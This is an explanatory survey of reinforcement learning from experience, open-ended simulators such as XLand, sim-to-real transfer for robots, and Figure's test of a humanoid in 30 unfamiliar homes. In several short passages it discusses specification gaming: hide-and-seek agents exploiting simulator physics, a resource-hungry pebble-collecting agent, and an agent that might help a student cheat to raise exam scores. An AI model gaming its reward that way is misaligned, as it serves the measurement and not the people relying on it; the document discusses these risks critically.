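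Baker's team then tested what the agents had learnt about objects by training them further on five new tasks in the same world. They compared these agents with others that started from scratch and others previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks. On a test of object permanence, which involved counting boxes that had moved out of sight behind a wall, they did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents. Although they had built shelters in millions of games, they learnt to build one around a cylinder a little more slowly than those that started from scratch. The team suspects that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily. These results are much weaker evidence of understanding than the agents' box-stacking appears to be.

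### Why a simple reward might be enough

*Reward is enough* generalises from cases like AlphaZero and proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, predict a mess from conversation and persuade children to make less of it. On this view, the designer need not specify each ability, because an agent needs them all to maximise reward in a complicated environment, and many different rewards would produce much the same abilities.

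This goes further than the older "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of the four authors. That hypothesis, which the lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022) present alongside the newer one, is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number. It would be true even if designers had to reward every ability separately, for example by giving an agent a reward for each grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues claim that an agent would learn language without such rewards if it needed language to get something else.

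TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the thesis is too vague to mean much and that its supporters only show that known abilities are consistent with it. This criticism applies to the squirrel example, since almost any behaviour can be described after the fact as maximising something. AlphaZero is better evidence because its designers chose the reward first and then found out which abilities it produced. But Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need. Their hypothesis could be correct but of no use to engineers if an agent needed a billion years of experience.

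*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes an algorithm that would produce general AI automatically. The algorithm would have to generate the designs of learning systems, the learning algorithms and the environments in which the systems learn. Most researchers instead follow what Clune calls the manual approach, in which people build general AI themselves. Clune thinks either approach could succeed first. Darwinian evolution shows that a simple process can produce general intelligence, though it took place across a whole planet. Clune's proposal also addresses the limits of hide-and-seek, which Baker's team thought unlikely to yield more than its six strategies. A program can make new games when agents have nothing more to learn from an existing one.

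### Worlds that generate new tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, DeepMind's simulator XLand, which combines computer-generated 3D landscapes with computer-generated games. Each player's goal is made of simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. A goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere". XLand can therefore produce hide-and-seek, capture the flag and a vast number of games that have no name. The player sees the world in first person. Each game lasts 900 time steps, and the player receives a reward of 1 for every step at which its goal is satisfied.

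Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything, so the system first tested each candidate by running the agent on it ten times and a player that moved at random another ten. The agent trained on the task only if it seldom scored highly but reliably did better than the random player, and if the random player earned little. DeepMind trained several agents at once with different thresholds for these conditions. When one agent was at least as good as another by every measure and better by some, a copy of it with slightly altered thresholds replaced the weaker agent.

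Early in training, the agents also played against themselves. After reaching a goal, an agent received a reward for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This encouraged the agent to keep changing things when it would otherwise have had good reason to stand still. When the researchers removed both this method and the selection of tasks, the agent failed to learn any meaningful policy.

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. It earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, all of them new combinations of world and game, and the rest were impossible even for a person. This is a low standard, since satisfying the goal for a single time step counts as earning some reward. A better measure is the agent's average reward on a selection of hand-made tasks, which was 39% of the maximum conceivable with no practice. After about half an hour of further training on each task, it averaged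 77%, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9%.

Two of the hand-made tasks show how far the skill extended. In one, the agent had to reach an object on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that never arose in training. It threw things around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether it was looking for a ramp or just moving things around. In the other task, the agent needed to build a ramp across a chasm to reach the object. It fell in and could not get out, a situation it had never faced because every place in its training worlds could be escaped.

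DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to learn during the test itself. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules to XLand that resemble simple chemical reactions. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent may not know the rule, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at the same task. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory does not, so the agent can use what it learned in earlier trials.

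AdA used a transformer to store and consult this memory. Training adjusted the network's parameters on a pool of 25 billion tasks, prioritizing those at the edge of its ability. During the test the parameters stayed fixed, and all further learning took place in memory. In effect, a slow learning process had produced a faster one, which is part of what Clune had called for. AdA's score improved with more trials on over 80% of the test tasks. It typically tried combinations until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently.

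Bauer and colleagues also gave 30 hand-made tasks to human players. Over the first few trials, AdA improved at least as fast as the players did, although they complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in XLand. AdA also solved some that people could not, probably because those tasks demanded difficult control. AdA adapts this quickly only after training for 100 billion steps, which is over 400 years of play at its normal 7.5 steps a second.

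In the mug example, AdA is good evidence on the third test, which is predicting what difference an action would make. It found hidden causes by intervening. However, programmers invented those causes, and knowing that spheres and cubes turn into other cubes doesn't help predict spilt coffee. The habit of experimenting might carry over, but DeepMind tested AdA only inside XLand.

### The objection to a single number

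All these agents learn from one reward number at a time. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is too little for general intelligence, because both animals and useful machines have to balance several aims. They would instead give agents a vector, a list with a separate reward for each aim.

Their mathematical argument concerns weighted sums, a common way to combine aims. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total, although most people would prefer it.

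Weighted sums fail in this example, but other single-number rewards can work. A designer could reward the robot for the lower of its two scores, and the balanced policy would then win by 4 to 0. XLand similarly rewards its agents only when every condition in one of the goal's options holds at once. Vamplew and colleagues describe a harder case, strict priorities, such as putting safety first and considering speed only to break ties. No single number can represent that ordering exactly when both quantities vary continuously.

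They also argue that an agent that has seen only a total reward cannot adapt when priorities change, whereas an agent with separate rewards can learn about all of them in advance. The XLand results are evidence against the general form of this claim. Stooke and colleagues switched the agent's goal partway through 500 test tasks, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one that started afresh with the new goal. It had trained with a single reward number at a time, but on a great variety of goals, and it received the current goal as an input. This training might not help with a goal of an entirely new kind.

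The reply's most persuasive argument is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, which might learn about tides, build tools and found a company to get more of them. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which an AI consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. They recommend keeping an agent's aims separate so that people can inspect the trade-offs and correct them. This would make some mistakes easier to find, but it would not have stopped the hide-and-seek agents from riding boxes, because that error was in the simulation's physics.

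### Why the approach lost its lead

By the time DeepMind presented AdA in January 2023, ChatGPT was two months old and most of the field's attention had moved to language models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, the lead author of *Reward is enough*, explain this shift. They argue that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to reality. Simulations, in their account, were closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended, with many rewards that are hard to define. Human text offered examples of an enormous range of tasks, so researchers largely gave up learning from experience to gain that breadth.

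XLand contained billions of tasks, but they all used four shapes, three colours and a short list of relations, and its agents failed when a task needed something outside that range. Someone has to program every addition to such a world. A language model could learn something about tax law or sick dogs because people had already written about them, but no XLand agent could have learnt about either, however long it played. It is also much harder to program a reward for giving good advice than one for standing near a purple sphere.

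Silver and Sutton think the change had a drawback, because a system that imitates people loses the ability to discover things for itself. AlphaZero, by contrast, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. They suggest that a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects their position with Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that the biggest advances come from systems that improve themselves with a great deal of computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

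### The remedy: experience outside the simulator

Silver and Sutton's solution is to let agents learn from the real world, including its digital parts. Each agent would have one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on what had worked. Agents would also act directly, by running programs, operating a computer or controlling laboratory equipment.

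The agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. In current practice, a person often judges an answer before anyone has tried it, so the system cannot learn that an answer was better than the judge thought. Silver and Sutton would have people rate a cake after tasting it instead of rating the recipe. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, the reward could be exam results. A separate network would choose and combine such measurements to fit the user's goal, and would change the combination if the user was dissatisfied. This accepts part of Vamplew's criticism because people can revise what goes into the reward, although the agent still maximises one number.

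The agent would plan with a world model, which predicts the results of each possible action, including the reward. The health assistant might predict how joining a gym would affect a person's heart rate and compare this with the effect of recommending a podcast. Unlike an ordinary simulator, the world model can correct itself when its predictions prove wrong.

The weak point is the reward, since an agent rewarded for a student's exam results might help the student cheat instead of learn. The hide-and-seek agents found errors in a world that their own designers had built, so real measurements probably have loopholes too. Silver and Sutton reply that user feedback can gradually correct a bad reward, but this depends on the user noticing the problem. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

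Later developments support some parts of the essay more than others. Its best example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Language models trained partly by reinforcement have since gone much further in mathematics, up to the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. In this work the reward comes from the environment, because a proof checker does not depend on anyone's opinion. But the models first learnt from human text, so experience has so far added to human data rather than replaced it. The essay also said that progress from human data alone was slowing, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than before.

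There has also been progress on learned learning algorithms, another of the three components on Clune's list. According to the newsletter post *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, Silver said in an interview that DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to discover a reinforcement-learning algorithm that outperformed those designed by people. DeepMind published work of this kind in *Nature* in 2025, with tests that included Atari video games.

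Agents that learn from long streams of experience are further off. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which an agent would need in order to learn over months. Silver has since founded a company to pursue learning from experience, and other groups are training simulators on video so that people don't have to program each world by hand. Learning in the real world is also limited by how fast events happen there. As Silver and Sutton point out, a drug trial cannot finish overnight however capable the agent is, and a robot cannot drop a real mug faster than gravity allows. A simulator can run thousands of falls at once, so many roboticists still train robots in simulation first and then try to transfer the skills to real ones.

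## Do skills learned in simulation work in the physical world?

Walking skills learned in simulation now usually work on physical robots. Results for handling objects range from near-perfect to very poor. Much of the difference comes from how a simulator calculates what happens when things touch.

### What a physics engine computes

The part of a simulator that moves things is called a physics engine. It advances the artificial world in small steps, often a few thousandths of a second long. As Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, explain, the engine has three jobs at each step. It finds which objects are touching, calculates the forces between them, and updates every speed and position. The update follows Newton's laws:

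M · v_new = M · v_old + (τ − b) · Δt + Jᵀλ

M describes the masses and how they are distributed, v gives the velocities, τ gives the forces from the motors, b covers gravity and the effects of rotation, and Δt is the length of the step. The last term adds the contacts. The hard part is finding λ, which is the push at each point of contact multiplied by Δt. Jᵀ converts λ into an effect on each joint or object.

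Contact forces follow three rules. Surfaces can push each other apart only while they touch, and they can never pull on each other. Friction cannot exceed the force pressing the surfaces together times a friction coefficient, μ. When surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the sliding. For example, a full mug weighing 0.4 kg presses on the table with about 3.9 newtons. If μ is 0.4 in the simulation, the simulated mug stays put until a sideways push exceeds about 1.6 newtons. If the real table is wet and μ is only 0.2, the real mug slides at about 0.8 newtons, so a push of one newton moves only the real mug.

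With many contacts, each force affects the others, and engines simplify the physics to save time. Some replace the circular limit on friction with a square, which makes friction up to 41% stronger along the diagonals. In MuJoCo, the engine OpenAI used for its robot hand, a surface starts to push on a sliding object slightly before the object reaches it. The gap is one millimetre for an object sliding at one metre a second, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a time step of two milliseconds. *Computation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's manual, argues that perfectly hard contact is also an approximation, because all real materials give a little. But it acknowledges that MuJoCo doesn't model the time soft materials take to recover. If a finger presses into foam, withdraws and quickly presses again, the simulated foam has already regained its shape.

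*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists many other ways simulators differ from reality. Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, so a paper cup never dents. Coffee does not slosh unless someone adds a model of liquid, and because complex flows are chaotic, even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular splash. Simulated motors usually deliver the requested force at once, whereas real motors lag, and they weaken as the battery drains. Real sensor readings can also arrive late, with errors that depend on light, temperature and movement.

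The survey distinguishes the reality gap, which is the set of differences between simulation and the physical world, from the performance gap, which is the difference in a policy's expected return between the two. Nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, but a policy can still perform well if those differences don't disrupt its behavior.

### Training in many slightly wrong worlds

Domain randomisation is the most common way to train such a policy. The training program draws new simulator settings for each attempt, such as friction, weight, delay and lighting, and looks for the policy π with the highest average return over all of them:

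maximise E[ V(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P

Here ξ is one full set of settings, P is the distribution the settings are drawn from, and V is the policy's expected return under ξ. If the physical world behaves roughly like some of the simulated ones, the policy should work there too.

A policy without memory has to use one compromise for all settings. Suppose a paper cup slips if the grip is below 3 newtons and crumples above 5. In half of the simulated worlds the motors deliver the force requested, and in the other half they deliver twice as much. The policy would have to request 3 to 5 newtons in the first half and 1.5 to 2.5 in the second, so no fixed request works in both. A policy with memory can squeeze lightly, measure how far the fingers move, and then choose the right force. Because this earns a higher average return, training favours policies that identify their setting while acting.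 The same ability helps on a physical robot, whose exact settings nobody knows.

### OpenAI's robot hand

Akkaya and colleagues relied on this effect for OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand. They trained the policy and the network that interpreted the camera images entirely in simulation. They matched the simulated hand to measurements of the real one. They modeled the cube as 26 rigid pieces and matched it to the real cube only roughly. A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, chose the moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube, so the project tested dexterity rather than puzzle-solving.

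In an earlier project, OpenAI had spent months choosing the randomised ranges by hand, but this time a program adjusted them automatically. Training began with a single group of settings based on measurements. The program then repeatedly moved one setting, such as friction, to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. The range grew if the average result was good enough and shrank if it was too poor. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8). Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and gave the policy roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

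The wider ranges also improved real-world performance on a simpler task, turning a block to one target position after another, where the maximum score was 50 successes in a row. After equal training time, a policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. The simulated scores did not predict which policy would work better on the real hand. Randomising the pictures had an even larger effect on the vision network. It cut the network's error in judging the cube's orientation from 129 degrees to about 8 in reality, while raising it from 4 degrees to about 7 in simulation.

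The team ran ten trials on the cube with each method of sensing the angles of its faces. In each trial, the hand had to scramble a solved cube, which is as physically difficult as solving one.

| How the system sensed the face angles | 15 face turns completed | All 26 face turns completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

Almost any scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns, so the full sequence was a hard test. But the 20% success rate came from only two successes in ten trials, and both used a specially built cube. Even in the camera-only trials, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

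The team also tested whether the policy was identifying the properties of its environment. In simulation, later flips of the cube took about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then recovered their speed. They also trained a small separate network to predict from that memory whether the cube was larger than average. Its accuracy was little better than chance at the start of a trial but rose above 80% within ten seconds. For the cube's weight, accuracy was only 50 to 60%, probably because weight made less difference to the task.

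### Why walking transfers well

Training in simulation has since become standard for legged robots. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper about robot hands, says that such training has "revolutionized legged locomotion" but that handling objects within the hand is still challenging.

In *SSR*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a control policy on 4,096 simulated copies of a humanoid robot, using a single graphics card. Given a commanded speed and direction, the policy used depth images and joint readings to decide how to move. With no further training, the physical robot climbed stairs in all 20 trials and descended them in all 20. It crossed an 80-centimetre gap in 19 of 20 trials and a 90-centimetre gap, wider than any in training, in 17 of 20. It also walked 1.3 kilometres outdoors in 40 minutes without a misstep.

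One likely reason for this success is that much of the relevant physics is in the robot's own body, which engineers can measure, while the ground is usually hard and doesn't move. A walking robot can also correct a small error with its next step. If this is right, transfer should be worse on ground that gives way, and there is some evidence that it is. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes a test on a gym mat six centimetres thick. Policies from every training run with ordinary domain randomisation fell, while those trained with artificial disturbances to the joint forces always got across. Sand is also difficult to simulate. In *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026), standard contact models could reproduce a robot's walking speed only after they were tuned.

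### Why handling objects is harder

A held object brings its own weight, shape and stiffness, and it may touch several fingers at once. Two studies that tested the same controllers in simulation and on physical robots, *RESET* (2026) and *DexSim2Real* (2026), found performance gaps of very different sizes:

| Study | Robot or task | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RESET* | Two-armed Franka, eight tasks | 96% | 95% |
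| *RESET* | Unitree G1 humanoid, four tasks | 84% | 33% |
| *DexSim2Real* | Stacking, ordinary randomisation | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| *DexSim2Real* | Stacking, randomisation guided by a large pretrained model | 93.1% | 85.7% |

A single wrong number in a simulator can make a skill much less reliable in the physical world. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The researchers attribute the low real scores on bin tasks largely to the plastic bin, which was much lighter than its simulated copy and moved easily when touched.

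A policy can perform poorly on a physical robot because it never learnt the task well in simulation, rather than because the skill failed to transfer. The best policy in *AffordSim* (2026), trained only on simulated data, hung a real mug on a rack in one of ten attempts and averaged 25% success over four tasks. But hanging was also the hardest kind of task in simulation, and the policy had not learnt it well there. By contrast, *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) reports 95.7% success on seven real tasks for skills practised in simulation with guidance from a human video. Reinforcement learning without that guidance succeeded in 16 of 35 trials, with 15 of those successes on three tasks.

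Adding real data to simulated training often helps. In *DEXTERA* (2026), three kinds of policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 35%, 16% and 37% of real attempts. With some real demonstrations added, they succeeded in 63%, 56% and 68%. Simulation has the advantage when variety matters more than accuracy. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid on walking to an object and then handling it, with starting points and objects moved from their usual places. A model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for one trained on 100 real demonstrations. Having eight times as many demonstrations gave the simulation-trained model an advantage, but the main reason to use a simulator is that it can produce more examples more easily.

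### Whose physics does the agent learn?

Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, show how an agent can learn a simulator's mistakes. They trained two walking policies for a humanoid, one of which lost reward for stepping near edges. In simulation, both succeeded on stairs and gaps more than 99.8% of the time. On the physical robot, the results were quite different:

| Terrain | With edge penalty | Without edge penalty |
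|---|---|---|
| Up stairs | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Down stairs | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Across a gap | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The policy trained without the penalty often put a foot partly over an edge. This saves effort, and the simulator's simplified contact physics makes it fairly safe, but a real foot can slip. People who knew how real feet slip corrected this by adding the penalty to the reward.

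Domain randomisation cannot fully solve this problem, because it usually varies the numbers in a simulator's equations but not the equations themselves. If the equations leave out liquid, varying friction or gravity will not teach a robot how coffee sloshes. Random disturbances can make a policy steadier in situations that the simulator does not cover. OpenAI's hand could still turn and flip the cube while wearing a rubber glove, or when researchers poked the cube with a toy giraffe. But this is a general ability to recover, which doesn't require knowing how a glove affects friction.

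An agent trained in a hand-written simulator therefore learns from the programmers' knowledge of mechanics, much as a language model learns from writers' knowledge of the world. The agent turns the simulator's equations for force and friction into skills that would be hard to program by hand, but any errors in the equations carry over to those skills. It has direct contact with physical objects only when it runs on a real robot. OpenAI's policy could then adjust to the particular cube in its hand, though mainly in ways that its varied training had prepared it for.

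In the mug example, these results are good evidence for the fourth ability, carrying out an action, as long as the simulator includes the relevant physics. They provide much less evidence about the other three. A policy that outputs only joint movements cannot output a prediction of what would have happened if the mug had been steel, even if it would grip a steel mug correctly. Many roboticists try to avoid the simulator's errors by using imitation learning on real robots, where the physics is correct but every example takes human time.

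## Why build robots, and how well do they now generalise?

Learning on physical robots is slow and expensive. Researchers who prioritise robots anyway usually start from a 1980s argument about which parts of intelligence are hard to build.

### The argument for a body

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, because people find seeing and moving easier than abstract reasoning. Moravec's explanation was that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve to see and move well, and large parts of the brain handle this without conscious effort. Abstract thought, which Moravec guessed is less than 100,000 years old,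 feels hard because people aren't very good at it yet, and it may need much less computation than picking up a cup.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, turned this into a research programme. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) points out that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple to add once a creature can sense and move well enough to survive. He therefore argued that researchers should build complete but simple creatures first, then work up to more complex ones.

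*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how such creatures work. Most robots of the time built a detailed internal map, planned a route on it and then moved, which went wrong if somebody moved a chair in the meantime. Brooks connected sensors to motors more directly, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". Herbert, a robot from the MIT laboratory, collected drink cans from people's offices. Its arm began to reach when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, without any signal from the rest of the program that the robot had reached a can. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between the fingers. If somebody took the can away, the beam stayed unbroken, and Herbert had no outdated map to correct.

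Moravec was right about the order in which machines would acquire abilities. By late 2026 language models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while one of the best household robots still failed in almost half of its attempts at three ordinary chores. Brooks had recommended building sensing and movement first, but this turned out to be unnecessary. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks acknowledged that language models had succeeded without the direct experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need, and called this "head spinning for most researchers, including me". Engineers need not follow the order in which evolution produced abilities. Language models could skip the early stages because they learnt from the writing of people who could already sense and move.

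People with severe motor impairments think normally, which also counts against the claim that a mind needs a body to develop. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles from early in life, are a better test of that claim than people paralysed as adults, who have already spent years handling things. Children with the more severe forms never walk. Von Gontard, Zerres and colleagues (2002) tested children and teenagers with the disease and found normal intelligence.

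A child can develop normal intelligence without ever walking. But these children can see, hear and feel, most can move their hands a little, and they can get a parent to drop the spoon again, so they have had plenty of practice at causing things to happen. They also inherited brains that evolved in animals that moved. A text-only language model has no senses and affects nothing during pretraining, and no human has ever been in that position. So the medical evidence leaves open whether a mind needs some way to sense and influence the world.

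Brooks's older argument also implies that a robot meant to acquire general knowledge of the physical world must work in places that nobody has prepared for it. Herbert worked in unprepared offices, although it could do only one thing. Until recently, few robots could work outside the rooms where they had trained.

### From camera image to movement

Most robots that follow spoken or written instructions now use a vision-language-action model. The model takes in current camera images, an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink", and usually the robot's current joint angles. A transformer processes these inputs together and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new pictures, and runs the model again.

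Each movement is a list of numbers, one for each joint or gripper. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 numbers per movement. The model π0, presented by the company Physical Intelligence in 2024, produces 50 movements at a time. On such a robot, that is 700 numbers for about one second of action. Predicting a sequence keeps the motion smooth and gives the model fewer chances to switch to a different motion halfway through a grasp.

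Developers train the model mainly by imitation, using recordings of people steering robots. The obvious training method, penalising the squared difference between the model's movement and the person's, fails when there is more than one good way to do a task. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and the mug it is reaching for. In half the recordings the person steers the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of the vase, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two, which sends the gripper straight into the vase.

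One remedy, which π0 uses, is called flow matching. The training program takes a recorded movement a and some random noise ε and mixes them:

x = τ · a + (1 − τ) · ε

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture x, τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise towards the recorded movement. When the robot acts, the model starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps. These steps lead to the left-hand or right-hand route depending on which side the starting noise lies, so the model produces a route that a person actually took.

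Reinforcement learning can then refine the policy, as it refines a chatbot after pretraining. The robot attempts the task itself, and a critic network estimates at each moment how close it is to success. For π*0.6 (2025), Physical Intelligence labelled every recorded action as better or worse than the critic had predicted, trained the model on both kinds, and then ran it with the "better" label as input. People also took over to correct the robot when it made mistakes, which provided examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures.

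Large models are too slow to react when a robot starts to fall, so companies often divide the work among several networks. In Helix 02, which the California company Figure presented in January 2026, one network handles language and planning, and a faster one turns input from all the sensors into commands for all the joints 200 times a second, as The Decoder reports. Below these is a third network for balance and whole-body movement. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained this third network on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and with reinforcement learning in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The design resembles Brooks's layers, although Figure's are learnt and the upper ones use far more computation than Herbert had.

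### Small errors over a long chore

A robot that does each step correctly 99% of the time will finish a 100-step chore only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), if every step must go right and the errors are independent. To finish 90% of the time, it needs about 99.9% reliability per step.

This calculation is too pessimistic for real robots. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, Figure describes two robots tidying a bedroom in two minutes and counts "thousands of consecutive correct decisions". If they had made 2,000 decisions at 99% reliability each, the chance of getting them all right would have been about two in a billion. Since the robots finished, either individual decisions are far more reliable than that or, more likely, most errors don't ruin the chore. For example, a robot can move its hand back if it is a centimetre off. If a robot notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes in the 100-step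 chore, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing rises from 37% to 90%.

Recovery is therefore as important as accuracy, but it only helps with mistakes that can be undone. A robot can pick up a toy it has dropped, but if it tips over a full mug of coffee, it has failed the task.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published the most extensive test so far of a humanoid in homes it had never seen. "We rented 30 homes in the Bay Area," wrote the company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), who also posted about four hours of video. The robot, a Figure 03 controlled by a new model called Helix 2.5, had to do three chores. The Chinese technology desk 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (Tencent Technology, on how Figure rented 30 homes for a housework exam) describes what counted as success:

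| Chore | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All of the 13 to 15 toys put away |
| Folding towels | Each towel completely folded and in the basket |
| Making the bed | Pillows and duvet corners in the top third of the bed, and the duvet flat |

There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to intervene even once for safety. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article in 爱范儿, another Chinese technology outlet, reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, and that the evaluation was blind. If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because there were about 14 trials per home and a cramped bedroom would affect several of them.

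The result is zero-shot for homes and objects but not for tasks. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and did not adjust the model to them. It also set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the test, and had an AI model and then human reviewers check that none of them appeared in the data for the three chores. The robot worked with whatever beds, sofas and folding surfaces the homes contained. But Figure had already trained it on all three chores in other places, and had made a separate policy for each from one base model, as the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains.

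The base model was trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people going about everyday activities, uploaded by paid contributors around the world. To find out what Index contributed, Figure trained a second set of policies with the same architecture, settings and chore data but without Index, and these succeeded in 9% of trials. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the improvement can't have come mainly from watching people do those chores. The robot seems to have learnt something more general from the videos about how hands and bodies deal with objects. This may include how to recover from mistakes, since it would step back after a bad grasp, change its stance, or walk round to the other side of the bed.

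The jump from 9% to 56% exaggerates how much the individual movements improved, because the scoring is all-or-nothing. Suppose the overall rates applied to the living-room chore and each of 14 toys was an independent attempt. A robot with an 84% chance of putting away each toy would clear the room 9% of the time, and one with a 96% chance would clear it 56% of the time. With a 99% chance per toy, the rate would be 87%. A modest further improvement in each grasp could therefore make the robot look much more capable in the next test.

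Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model, which had already learnt from pictures and text. Its successor, Helix 2.5, started from random numbers and was pretrained only on Index. So a robot can learn to work in unfamiliar homes without starting from a language model. But the experiment's control policies also started from random numbers, so it does not show whether a vision-language model would have been a better starting point than Index.

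Figure makes two further claims, both promising but narrower than they sound. The first is that Helix 2.5 needed half as much chore data as a Helix 02 policy to reach a similar success rate. This is a real gain, because Helix 02 had the advantage of data from the place where it was tested, but each chore must still be taught. The second claim concerns scaling. Figure trained four models on increasing portions of Index, the largest eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure used the smaller runs to predict the error of the largest and missed by 0.54% of the whole range. As with the early scaling laws for language models, the curve can be used to forecast prediction error but not useful work. Figure also varied only the amount of data, not the size of the model.

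The main reason for caution is that Figure designed, ran and reported the test of its own product. The strict scoring and published video make the test more credible than the usual demonstration, but the company chose the chores and the homes. 爱范儿 was disappointed that the test covered only three chores, and noted that rented houses may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet or charging cables between the cushions. Mistakes also do little damage in all three chores, because toys, towels and bedding seldom break.

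### How other robot models compare

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a division of labour like that in Helix 02. A reasoning model looks at the room, talks to the user, plans the steps and checks whether each has worked, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into movement. For the first time, Google's model could control a whole humanoid rather than just its upper body. When told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, an Apollo 2 robot walked to the table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. The reasoning model can keep track of tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

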